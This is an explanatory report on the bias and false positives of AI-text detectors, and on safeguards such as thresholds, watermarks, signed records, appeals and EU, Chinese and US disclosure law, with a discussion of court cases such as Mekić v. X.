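The most useful safeguards are fairly simple. An operator can test a detector on human writing from its own platform, refuse to score very short texts, and ask for evidence other than style before reducing anyone's reach. These steps mainly prevent careless deployment. Reducing accidental bias also requires checking the detector separately for each group, and sometimes retraining it. Deliberate manipulation is hardest to stop because the people responsible may also control the safeguards.

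### Setting the threshold

A detector's default threshold is often wrong for a particular platform. *RAID* (2024), a benchmark for detectors, found that trained classifiers often flagged more than 10% of human texts at commonly used thresholds and never flagged less than 1%. A threshold that suits one language may also fail in another. In *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026), a threshold meant to flag 5% of human-written English texts flagged 11.82% of Spanish ones.

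An operator can instead derive the threshold from human texts, as *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (2025) does using conformal prediction. In the simplest version, the operator scores 999 human texts from the platform. To limit false positives to 1%, it sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score. A new human text is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 10 in 1,000 chance of scoring above the threshold. This works with any detector, but only if the new texts resemble the ones used to set the threshold. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 human texts, and a limit of 0.01% requires at least 9,999.

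Like a policy cap, this limit applies to all writers together, so the operator has to repeat the test on human texts from each group. If the groups need different thresholds, no choice is fair in every respect. In the earlier bell-curve example, group A's average score is 0, group B's is 1 and the model's is 4. Suppose that some members of both groups post the model's text unchanged.

| Rule | Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts caught |
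|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal detection rates | 2.72 | 2.72 | A 0.33%, B 4.3% | A 90%, B 90% |
| Equal false positive rates | 2.33 | 3.33 | A 1%, B 1% | A 95%, B 75% |
| One threshold, chosen to protect B | 3.33 | 3.33 | A 0.04%, B 1% | A 75%, B 75% |

Under the first rule, human writers in B are 13 times as likely to be flagged as those in A. Under the second, members of B who post AI text escape detection about five times as often as members of A who do so. The operator could equalise both rates only by making the detector worse for A, for example by ignoring some of the flags on A's posts at random.

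Flags can be less reliable for one group even when false positive rates are equal. If models wrote 40% of group A's posts and 10% of group B's, about 1.5% of the second rule's flags in A would be wrong, compared with 11% in B.

For soft censorship, the false positive rate matters most, because a false flag can make one writer lose most of their readers, while a missed AI post takes a little of each reader's time. The third rule is probably the most practical, because the platform needs test texts from each group but doesn't have to know which group any user belongs to. With separate thresholds, it would have to record or guess users' first language, dialect or politics, and spammers could pretend to belong to the group with the higher threshold.

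Jung, Fuertes-Panizo and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Adaptive Threshold Optimization for Robust AI-Generated Text Detection*, grouped texts without needing to know who wrote them, using length, formality, positive or negative tone, and a personality type that software inferred from the writing. An algorithm learned a detection threshold for each of the 60 groups. Across nine detectors, the average gap between the groups with the highest and lowest false positive rates fell from 95 percentage points to 43.

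Accuracy fell only slightly, from 63.8% to 63.4%, but guessing would have achieved 50%. The detectors became less unequal but were still too inaccurate to use. It is also unclear how much the separate thresholds helped. In a simpler version with 15 groups, all the learned thresholds were between 0.970 and 0.998, while the single thresholds used for comparison were 0.5 and 0.29. A single threshold of about 0.98 might also have closed much of the gap.

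### What a threshold can't fix

No threshold can fully protect someone whose writing closely resembles a model's. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, bases this argument on a standard mathematical limit. For a detector that judges a single text with no other information, the limit for any one writer is:

f ≥ c − d

Here f is the false positive rate for that writer and c is the share of AI texts the detector catches. The distance d measures how much the writer's texts differ from the model's, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). For group B in the example, d is about 0.87, so a detector that catches 90% of AI texts must wrongly flag at least 3.4% of B's texts. The detector in the table wrongly flags 4.3%.

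Garland concludes that better engineering can't remove this problem and that a detector's score should never be the only evidence of misconduct. The conclusion about evidence is sound, but the engineering limit matters only where human and AI texts overlap substantially. The best detectors' low error rates suggest that most long English texts written by people overlap very little with AI text.

To catch text from new models, a detector may need a threshold that flags much more human writing. One of Smirnov's classifiers wrongly flagged 5.5% of formal student essays when set to catch 90% of familiar AI text. When set to catch 90% of text from models it had not seen, it wrongly flagged 69% of formal human writing from other collections.

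Changing the threshold also does little to protect people who use a model to polish their own work. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, the detector Pangram flagged about 80% of lightly edited research abstracts at every threshold between 0.4 and 0.6. A platform that allows such editing can't enforce its rule with the score alone.

### Refusing to judge short texts

A minimum text length is easy to introduce and prevents many careless mistakes. Dutta and colleagues excluded tweets and similar posts from their audit because they found that such posts gave detectors too little information and led to more false positives. In Jung and colleagues' data, detectors also wrongly flagged human texts of up to 1,000 characters more often than longer ones.

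The right minimum text length depends on the detector. An operator can find it by cutting long human-written texts to different lengths and checking at which lengths the false positive rate exceeds the acceptable limit. Scores for individual sentences need particular caution. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes research in which detectors did poorly on short segments, on texts where a person and a model took turns, and on AI sentences that a person had edited.

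If a detector declines to judge a text, that must not count against the writer. If a feed recommended only posts that a detector had cleared, people who write short posts would lose readers because their posts were too short to judge.

### Retraining on wrongly flagged texts

If a detector keeps flagging the same kind of human writing, its developer can add those texts to the training data, labelled as human. Dutta and colleagues tested this on RAIDAR, one of the detectors in their audit. They trained it on human posts from before 2019 and AI paraphrases of them, then ran it on other posts known to be human. They added the half of its false positives with the highest confidence scores to the training data and retrained it. They repeated this until it flagged only 1% of human texts in their tests.

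At ICWSM 2026, a social media research conference, Dutta and colleagues reported a much smaller improvement on YouTube comments from 2019. The table shows the share of comments flagged, with 95% margins of error.

| Channel | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 13.85% ± 2.34 | 11.00% ± 2.20 |
| MSNBC | 16.90% ± 4.71 | 15.33% ± 2.17 |
| Fox News | 14.80% ± 1.46 | 9.26% ± 2.69 |

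Retraining reduced false positives by more than a third on Fox comments but by less than a tenth on MSNBC comments, so the gap between the two channels widened from 2.1 to 6.1 percentage points. The margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain the widening, but a company that looked only at the average would not have noticed it.

One possible cause is that the method selects the most confident mistakes without checking which groups' writing they involve. If most of them resemble one group's comments, that group benefits most. A developer could instead select mistakes from each group separately and measure each group's false positive rate again after retraining.

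It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. Retraining lowered RAIDAR's flag rates on comments from 2024 by less than one percentage point on all three channels. Some of those flags may have been correct, but RAIDAR may also have learned to recognize older comments, which would help today's writers much less.

Retraining mainly helps with accidental bias. It can also weaken a bias that an outsider planted in the training data, if the company finds the affected texts.

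### Watermarks

A watermark is evidence of a text's origin that doesn't depend on its style. A model often has several equally good options for the next word, such as "overcast" and "grey", and normally picks one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a secret key and the few preceding words can determine the choice instead. Readers notice no difference, but anyone with the key can check whether the words match it more often than expected by chance.

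In a simplified version of watermarking, a key divides the possible words into two halves at each step, and the model favours one half. Someone who doesn't know the key will pick a favoured word about half the time. A 200-word human text would therefore contain about 100 favoured words, and fewer than one in 50,000 such texts would contain 130 or more. This holds for formal prose, dialect and learners' English, so a watermark check should not flag one group's own writing more often than another's. As the blogger Sean Goedecke points out, a person is much more likely to write like Claude by accident than to reproduce a watermark.

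Text watermarks became common only recently. Google DeepMind published its method, SynthID-Text, in 2024. According to the newsletter writer mvidmar, Google was the only company using a text watermark in the first half of 2026, in Gemini. Anthropic announced its own version of SynthID-Text in August 2026, in response to EU rules. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, all the company's current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, now support it worldwide. In October, OpenAI announced that it would watermark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU within weeks (Sharma, 2026, *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark*).

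At a false positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's watermark detector catches about 80% of 200-token watermarked passages, but only 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). That false positive rate is about a hundred times that of the best style-based detectors on long English prose. But a watermark's false positives should be more or less random across texts, so they are unlikely to hit the same person repeatedly.

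A missing watermark doesn't prove that a person wrote the text. The text may come from a model without a watermark, or from another company's model with a different key. It may also be too short for the watermark to be detected, or someone may have paraphrased it. Factual passages and code carry a weaker watermark because the model has fewer suitable words to choose from. If a platform gave unmarked posts more reach, it would reward people who hide their use of AI.

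A detected watermark doesn't prove that a model was the author. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Claude's translations carry the mark too, because Claude chooses every word. Someone who writes an essay in Ukrainian and has Claude translate it would be marked as an AI user, while a native English speaker who wrote the same essay without AI would not. *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (Waters, 2026) reports that some Claude users have already objected that people could misread the mark in such cases. A platform that downranked all marked text could harm non-native writers even if its detector made no mistakes.

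Someone could also try to frame a human writer by forging a mark. Dutta and colleagues cite research from 2023 showing that attackers can get human text classified as AI-written and so damage the writer's reputation. A study for the European Commission (2026) includes difficulty of forgery in its criteria for a reliable technique. Even a genuine mark can mislead, because an editor may have run the text through a model without telling the writer. Platforms should therefore treat a mark as a reason to ask questions, and let the writer answer them.

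A writer whose text is disputed may need access to the watermark detector to respond. Anthropic currently offers access to eligible organisations, such as regulators, media, researchers and educational bodies, and to some companies. An individual writer would probably have to ask one of them to check the text.

### Signed records and drafting histories

A signed record is a note attached to a file, identifying the software that made or processed it. Its cryptographic signature stops matching if someone alters the contents. Claude attaches these records to supported file types, including PNG and JPEG images, using C2PA, an open standard that camera manufacturers also use. Anyone can check them with a free tool.

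The signature makes these records much harder to forge than a writing style, but they are easy to lose. Copying text out of a file leaves the record behind, and converting the file or taking a screenshot can remove it. The records are therefore more useful to an editor who receives original files than to a platform where people paste in text. OpenAI also says that its records don't identify who created the content.

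For someone who wrote without AI, a drafting history is often better evidence than a detector score. Word processors such as Google Docs can save versions of a document, so a writer can show an editor how a piece developed over several days. A history with false starts and rearranged paragraphs is hard to explain if a model wrote the whole text at once. It isn't proof, since a patient person could retype a model's answer and add some changes. A missing history is even weaker evidence of AI use, because people also write on paper, dictate, or paste from a notes app.

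Writers who share their drafting histories can also lose much of their privacy. The histories may reveal when someone works, what they deleted, and who else edited the text. A journalist's early draft might name a confidential source, and a political writer's might contain opinions they decided not to publish. A detailed keystroke log could reveal a disability that affects typing.

It would therefore be unfair to require a history from everyone a detector flags, especially if it flags one group more often, because that group would have to give up more privacy to be believed. A fairer rule would let writers who appeal offer either a history or other evidence, such as notes or a conversation about the piece. Only the person deciding the appeal should see the history, and the platform should delete it afterwards.

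### What platforms and editors can do

A platform can avoid much of the problem by ranking posts on something other than style. It could limit accounts that publish hundreds of near-identical posts a day, or recommend posts that readers save and discuss. A person who writes one formal post a week would then run little risk of being penalised for sounding like a model. LinkedIn's comment filter already relies partly on behaviour.

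These measures have biases of their own. Readers' reactions favour people who already have an audience, and readers who assume that a foreign writer used AI may ignore a good post. Rules about behaviour could flag a newsroom for publishing often. The platform would still have to compare reach between groups, but it would no longer penalise people directly for the way they write.

Human review helps most when reviewers judge whether a post is worth reading. It helps much less when they guess whether AI wrote it, because people are often bad at that. It would be better for reviewers to read the post before they see the detector's score, since the score could influence them.

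The main obstacle to human review is the staff time it takes. In the earlier example of a community where models write 10% of posts, the detector flagged 148 of every 1,000 posts, and people had written 54 of those. An editor with 1,000 submissions could read all 148. A platform with a million posts a day would need more than 600 full-time reviewers, even at two minutes per flagged post. It could start with accounts that the detector flags repeatedly, since these include the heaviest users of AI and the people whose natural style most often triggers false flags.

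Writers can't appeal against a limit they don't know about, so the platform should tell them which post it limited, whether a detector's score contributed, and how to challenge the decision. Someone who doesn't rely on the same detector should decide the appeal. Appeals should also be quick, because most posts get most of their views early. If an appeal succeeds after a week, the platform should recommend the post again as if it were new.

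Successful appeals would also give the company human-written texts that its detector had mistaken for AI output, which it could use for retraining. But those texts would come mostly from people with the time and confidence to appeal, so the company would still need to look for mistakes in texts by people who don't appeal.

Authors can also explain how they work. Readers who scan a Substack post see the author's "How I make this" statement, if there is one. In an early selection published by Substack, one writer whose first language isn't English compares using AI to working with a copy editor and says, "It shapes the prose, never the substance." A reader who saw only a high detector score could easily have assumed that a model supplied the ideas.

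These statements protect a writer's credibility more than their reach, and only if readers believe them, since anyone can claim not to use AI. Readers may also become suspicious of authors who don't publish one. Monica Hebert, a 70-year-old who uses AI tools, called Substack's scan a moral purity test in disguise, because a detector can't identify who had the original thought or lived the experience. Substack responded to one complaint within days by letting authors switch off scanning for a post without scanning it first.

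Notices and appeals can help with all three versions of the problem, because they let writers discover and correct a mistake whatever caused it. They are weakest against deliberate manipulation by the platform, which could leave some decisions out of its notices.

### What model developers can do

A developer can offer several writing styles so that users don't all sound alike. A non-native speaker could then correct their grammar without taking on the formal, noun-heavy prose of a typical assistant. But most people would probably keep the default style, and current models retain some of its features even when told to write differently.

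Offering more styles could also increase false flags. In the bell-curve example, one model with two styles, averaging −3 and 4, would have the same effect as two competing models with those averages, so a detector that uses a single feature would wrongly flag about 4.6% of each group. Detectors that use many features would make fewer of these errors, but a distinctive style would still help them identify AI text. Watermarking reduces this problem because a watermarked model can vary its style and its text can still be identified, at least until someone rewrites it.

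Before releasing each new version of a model, developers can also test whether its style resembles the writing of particular groups. They can train a simple detector on the model's output and check whether the detector flags any group's writing more often than before. An outside auditor can do this only after release, when the new style may already have reached millions of people.

If the new version raises one group's false positive rate, the developer could adjust the style in post-training. It could also send sample output to detector companies before release, to give them time to add more of the group's human writing to their training data. The test would catch an accidental shift but would not stop a deliberate one. Even then, a dated record of the results would make it harder to claim later that nobody knew.

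## What must platforms and developers disclose?

In the European Union, a platform that demotes a post for breaking the law or its own terms has to tell the author and give reasons. The law is unsettled on whether this duty covers a post demoted only because a filter judged it generic. The United States has no comparable federal duty. No major AI law seems to require a developer to announce a change in its model's writing style.

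### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on how platforms handle what their users post. It has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to the rest since February 2024. The table summarises the four most relevant articles, using the text published by the Council of the EU (2022).

| Article | What the platform owes | To whom |
|---|---|---|
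| 17 | Clear and specific reasons for restricting a post's visibility, which includes demoting it | The author |
| 20 | A free complaints system, open for at least six months after the decision | The author, and anyone who reported the post as illegal |
| 27 | The main criteria for recommending posts, and why some count more than others | Anyone who reads the terms |
| 40 | Data for checking compliance and for research on systemic risks | Regulators and vetted researchers |

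Article 17 applies to every service that hosts users' posts. Articles 20 and 27 exempt most small companies, and Article 40 covers only platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as LinkedIn.

The platform must give the author its reasons by the day the restriction starts. The reasons must include the facts behind the decision, the rule the post broke, any use of software to find the post or make the decision, and the ways to challenge the decision. If a platform demoted a post because of a detector's score, the writer would learn that software was involved, but not necessarily the score. The main exception is for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which roughly means advertising spam.

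Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints, so software alone can't make them. A writer who loses can go to court or to an independent dispute body, which normally has 90 days to decide and can't bind the platform. A writer who wins after three months mainly gains protection for later posts. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram didn't let users support their appeals with explanations or evidence, which a writer accused of using AI would need to do.

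Article 15 could fill the biggest gap in what LinkedIn has published about its filter, because it requires yearly reports on automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. The largest platforms must break these figures down by official EU language, but the language of a post may not be the author's first language. A report could therefore show that errors are more common in Polish posts than in English ones, but not that they are more common for Poles who write in English.

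### Does a low quality score count?

Article 17 covers a restriction only if the platform imposed it because the post was illegal or incompatible with its terms. A platform could argue that a generic post breaks no rule and simply ranks low, like most posts. The rules on complaints and error rates have much the same limit.

In *An end to shadow banning*, the legal scholar Paddy Leerssen (2023) suggests identifying demotion by looking at how a feed is built. Facebook's system, for example, first gathers candidate posts and scores each one by its predicted relevance to the reader. Separate checks, such as one for clickbait, then lower some of the scores. Leerssen counts that reduction as a demotion because it can be compared with the original score. LinkedIn's filter for generic posts probably counts as demotion too, since it withholds recommendations for a reason other than predicted interest.

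It is still unclear whether the post broke the platform's terms. Article 14 may help the author, because it requires platforms to state in their terms any restrictions they place on users' posts. If LinkedIn must include its limit on generic posts, a generic post is arguably incompatible with those terms. LinkedIn could reply that this would turn every ranking preference into a rule. On a narrower reading, a platform that changes its recommendations to reduce a whole category of posts owes the public a general explanation, and owes individual reasons only if it targets specific posts. A classifier that labels posts one at a time falls between these two cases, and no court seems to have decided the point.

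A platform could also avoid the question by building style into the relevance score. Leerssen describes how Facebook did something similar with "angry" reactions. It found that they correlated with low-quality content and disinformation, so it reduced their weight in the score to zero. The affected posts lost reach, although no separate check had demoted them.

| How the platform uses style | Individual reasons owed? | General disclosure owed? |
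|---|---|---|
| Its terms ban AI-written posts, and it demotes a post for breaking the ban | Yes | Yes |
| A separate filter limits generic posts, which the terms don't ban | Arguable | Yes, at least if the filter is a main criterion |
| Style is one of many signals in the relevance score | Probably not | Only if it is among the most significant |

General disclosure is a poor substitute for individual reasons. The law firm Freshfields points out in *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA* that Article 27 doesn't oblige a platform to explain every factor it uses. A platform might try to satisfy the article with a line about favouring high-quality posts. A writer would not learn from that line which of their posts had lost reach or how often the filter is wrong.

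Article 40 is more promising for finding bias. Researchers could ask for filter scores and view counts, which outsiders otherwise can't get, and compare them between groups of writers. They must apply through a national regulator and show their work concerns a systemic risk, such as a threat to free expression or equal treatment. The full procedure opened only in October 2025. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

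Readers also have some control, because the largest platforms must offer a feed that doesn't use profiling, meaning it doesn't rely on readers' personal data. In October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled in a case about how hard this option was to find and keep on Facebook and Instagram. Meta appealed, but had changed its design for Dutch users by January 2026, according to DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026). A feed without profiling could still use a style filter, because the filter works on the text and doesn't need data about the reader. A purely chronological feed would protect writers from such a filter, because it orders posts only by time.

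### Danny Mekić against X

Mekić, a Dutch PhD candidate with about 20,000 followers, paid for a Premium account on X. In October 2023 he posted a news story about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child abuse material. X's software mistakenly flagged the post as possible abuse content, and X restricted his whole account. His name no longer came up as a suggestion, and his posts disappeared from search results and from the feeds of people who didn't follow him. He found out from other users. X's lawyers confirmed the restriction in January 2024, after X had lifted it.

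X argued that Article 17 of the DSA covers restrictions on specific posts but not on a whole account, and that the company couldn't be expected to send explanations at its scale. The Amsterdam District Court (2024) rejected both arguments. It reasoned that hiding an account also hides its posts, and that the DSA places heavier duties on large platforms.

The judge found that X had breached Article 17 but refused to declare the breach formally, because Mekić by then knew the reasons and had claimed no harm from not being told. Some summaries say the court did declare it, including *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* (Golunova, 2024). The court did formally declare that X had broken its contract with Mekić. The judge considered X's terms unfair to consumers because they let X withdraw paid features at any time and for any reason. X had to pay Mekić $1.87, his subscription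 fee for the days of the restriction, and provide him with a working point of contact.

A writer who loses reach for sounding like AI would have a harder case than Mekić. X admitted restricting his account and linked the restriction to its rules on child abuse material, so the judge didn't have to consider a quality score. Anyone can check whether an account has vanished from search, but a lower position in other people's feeds is much harder to prove, as Leerssen (2024) explains in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*. Damages could be larger than Mekić's, though. Leerssen mentions a Belgian court that awarded the politician Tom Vandendriessche about €27,000 because Meta had wrongly restricted his visibility without telling him. That case rested on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

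Mekić also got more information under the GDPR than under the DSA. In a separate case, the Amsterdam court ordered X to explain the automated decision and hand over data including his reputation scores, the labels on his account and notes from its moderation system, Guano. X offered some of this if he signed a confidentiality agreement, but he refused, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions*. MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026) reports that he had received only about 10% of his data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered extensive access on 14 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data* (2026).

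If a platform stores an AI score or a "generic" label with someone's posts, the same right might cover it, even if Article 17 doesn't apply. A data request is probably the most practical first step for a writer in the EU, but the writer would have to suspect something before making one.

### Labelling AI text in the EU and China

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act puts the main duty on the company that provides the text generator, which must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. An amendment in July 2026 gave existing systems more time. Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, and newer ones had to comply from 2 August, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Both dates have now passed. The Commission has published guidelines, and there is a voluntary code of practice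 on marking, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

The Act exempts tools that help with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's text or its meaning. A spelling checker clearly qualifies, but a model that rewrites a learner's clumsy sentences may not. Many of the people at risk of false flags use models in this way.

Organisations that publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest have a separate duty to tell readers that AI generated it. As ComplianceHub.Wiki notes, they are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Neither duty requires a platform to guess who wrote a post.

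China's rules do. Since 1 September 2025, platforms there have had to check posts for signs of AI and label them in one of three ways:

- A post gets a label as AI-generated if its file carries a hidden AI mark.
- It gets a label as possibly AI-generated if it has no mark but the user declares that AI made it.
- It gets a label as suspected AI content if there is neither a mark nor a declaration, but the platform detects a visible AI label or other traces of generation.

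A file's hidden mark is lost when its text is copied and pasted, so the platform often has to look for other signs of AI use, and a detector's score is an obvious one. The rules set no maximum false positive rate for detectors.

A duty to guess can increase false accusations because it changes which mistake costs the platform more. Let p be the probability that a post is AI-written, M the cost to the platform of missing an AI post, and F the cost of wrongly labelling a human one. The platform minimises its expected costs if it labels a post whenever:

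p > F / (F + M)

If missing an AI-written post and wrongly labelling a person's post are equally bad for a platform, it labels posts that are more likely than not to be AI-written. If the authorities punish missed AI posts so severely that missing one is nine times as bad for the platform as wrongly labelling a person's post, it labels every post with more than a 10% chance of being AI-written. About nine in ten of the posts just above that threshold are by people.

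Groups whose style resembles a model's would suffer most. In the earlier bell-curve example, catching 99% of AI text instead of 90% would raise the false positive rate from 0.33% to about 5% for group A, and from 4.3% to about 25% for group B.

The Chinese approach has some advantages over silent downranking. The label is visible, so the author can object to it, and the word "suspected" signals uncertainty. The rules also forbid harming others through improper labelling. But readers may take the label as confirmation that AI wrote the text, and there seem to be no public figures on how often Chinese platforms label human writing by mistake.

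### The United States

American law gives platforms much more freedom. Moody v. NetChoice concerned two state laws from 2021. Florida's law restricted how large platforms could remove or demote certain users' posts, and Texas's barred them from discriminating by viewpoint. In 2024 the Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts because those courts hadn't considered the laws' full range of uses. But the majority said that a platform makes expressive choices when it selects and orders posts under its own standards, and that a state may not override those choices to achieve a better balance of views.

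A filter that applies a company's own idea of good writing would probably get the same protection. But the majority didn't decide how to treat feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform is still making an expressive choice if it leaves an AI tool to decide what counts as "hateful". One could ask the same about a classifier that decides what counts as slop.

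Platforms that have a right to curate content may still have to disclose their decisions. Both state laws also required platforms to explain individual decisions to users, and Florida's covered shadow bans. The Supreme Court didn't rule on whether these requirements were valid, and told the lower courts to consider whether they unduly burden the platforms' speech. A rule like Article 17 might therefore survive in the United States, though later in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech.

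US regulators can act more easily against false advertising. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Workado, which advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. In independent testing, the detector was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose content. Workado had told customers that it developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but according to the FTC, the model had been trained to classify only academic writing. The final order, from August 2025, bans Workado from making claims about the accuracy of its detectors without reliable evidence and requires it to notify customers.

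The order protects buyers from exaggerated claims but does much less for writers a detector flags. A platform can still use a poor detector, and a vendor that advertises no accuracy figure has nothing to substantiate. A detector with a true figure can still be severely biased against one group, because the figure is an average over all the texts tested.

### What developers disclose about style

Leading developers publish more about how they want their models to behave than about how the models write. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude deal mostly with values, safety and helpfulness. Their advice on prose is general, such as to be clear and direct, and fits many styles. A developer that secretly wanted its model to sound like a particular group would be unlikely to say so in these documents.

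Published system prompts are more specific. Anthropic posts dated prompts for its Claude apps, and they have included instructions on style. In one from 2025, for example, Anthropic told Claude not to start an answer by praising the question. These prompts don't apply when other companies build products on Claude. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025, after an unauthorised change made the chatbot bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations.

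Readers may not learn much even from a complete prompt. When Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, xAI blamed an update that added several instructions, including one telling Grok to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering. Most people reading that line beforehand would probably have thought it harmless. Prompts also can't show a style that a developer has built in through fine-tuning or a style vector.

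Release notes could cover every method, but developers choose what to include. After OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 for making ChatGPT too flattering, it promised to announce even subtle changes. Release notes across the industry still seem far from complete, because Chauvin and colleagues could directly match only one of the lasting changes they detected to a provider's public list.

Governments ask for slightly more disclosure. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their main design choices and what they designed the model to optimise, and to give this information to the EU's AI Office on request. If a provider documented this honestly, a regulator who asked the right question could discover that the model had been rewarded for some group's writing habits. A US executive order from July 2025 covers political slant, not prose style. It lets companies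 that sell models to federal agencies show that they are open about ideological judgements by disclosing system prompts and other documents.

None of this would reliably expose deliberate stylistic steering, because it all depends on developers describing their own intentions. It would be more useful for developers to publish each new version's answers to a fixed set of ordinary requests and keep older versions available to researchers. Outsiders could then measure how the style had changed, though they still wouldn't know why, and could rerun some of the requests to check that the published answers were typical.

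### How much should stay secret?

Platforms have a serious reason not to explain everything. If LinkedIn published its classifier, spammers could rewrite each post until it passed. Even if it only told authors when a post had been limited, a spammer could post a thousand variants and see which ones triggered a notice. Leerssen adds that explaining so many decisions costs money, and that spammers who learn of a penalty may open new accounts.

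How much harm disclosure would do depends on what the filter measures. If it measures whether a post has substance, a spammer would have to write a better post to get past it. If it mostly detects phrases such as "it's not X, it's Y", the spammer can delete them, and secrecy is protecting a weak filter. Leerssen also suspects that platforms exaggerate the danger because secrecy spares them bad publicity.

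Much of the conflict disappears if the law treats different kinds of information separately. The DSA combines the right to be told about a demotion with the rights to an explanation and an appeal, and Leerssen suggests separating the first from the other two. A platform could then tell a writer that it had limited a post without revealing which features of the text caused it. It could also delay notices to new accounts, because spammers rely on such accounts. False positive rates for each group of writers are safer still to publish, because a spammer could learn almost nothing from them about how to get a particular post past the filter.

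Trade secrets are the other common objection, and the Mekić appeal tested it. X had blacked out large parts of the Guano notes. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) reports that the appeal judges read the full version and considered the deletions section by section. They rejected most of X's arguments because X cited general risks without showing how these particular labels would help anyone evade its systems. X could withhold employees' names. It could also withhold the exact times of automated actions, because bots might exploit knowledge of how fast its systems respond, but Mekić could still learn the day of each action.

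Those labels concerned one user, and the court noted that some of them did not concern the underlying logic of X's system. A company would have a stronger case for secrecy if it were asked for a detector's full code, training data or thresholds. Confidential access is the usual compromise. Under the DSA, a platform can ask a regulator to change a researcher's request if fulfilling it would expose trade secrets or create a serious security risk, but the platform has to propose another way to provide suitable data. The law's preamble adds that commercial interests should not lead to researchers being refused data they need for their research.

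The largest platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors can see internal data and question staff, and the platform can remove confidential details from the published report. An auditor could therefore test a style filter on different groups' writing and report the error rates without revealing the filter. But the audits check compliance with the DSA's own rules, none of which limits false positives for any group. The audits also don't cover companies that only sell detectors or developers that only train models, and for them, outside checks of how their products affect different groups of writers remain largely voluntary.
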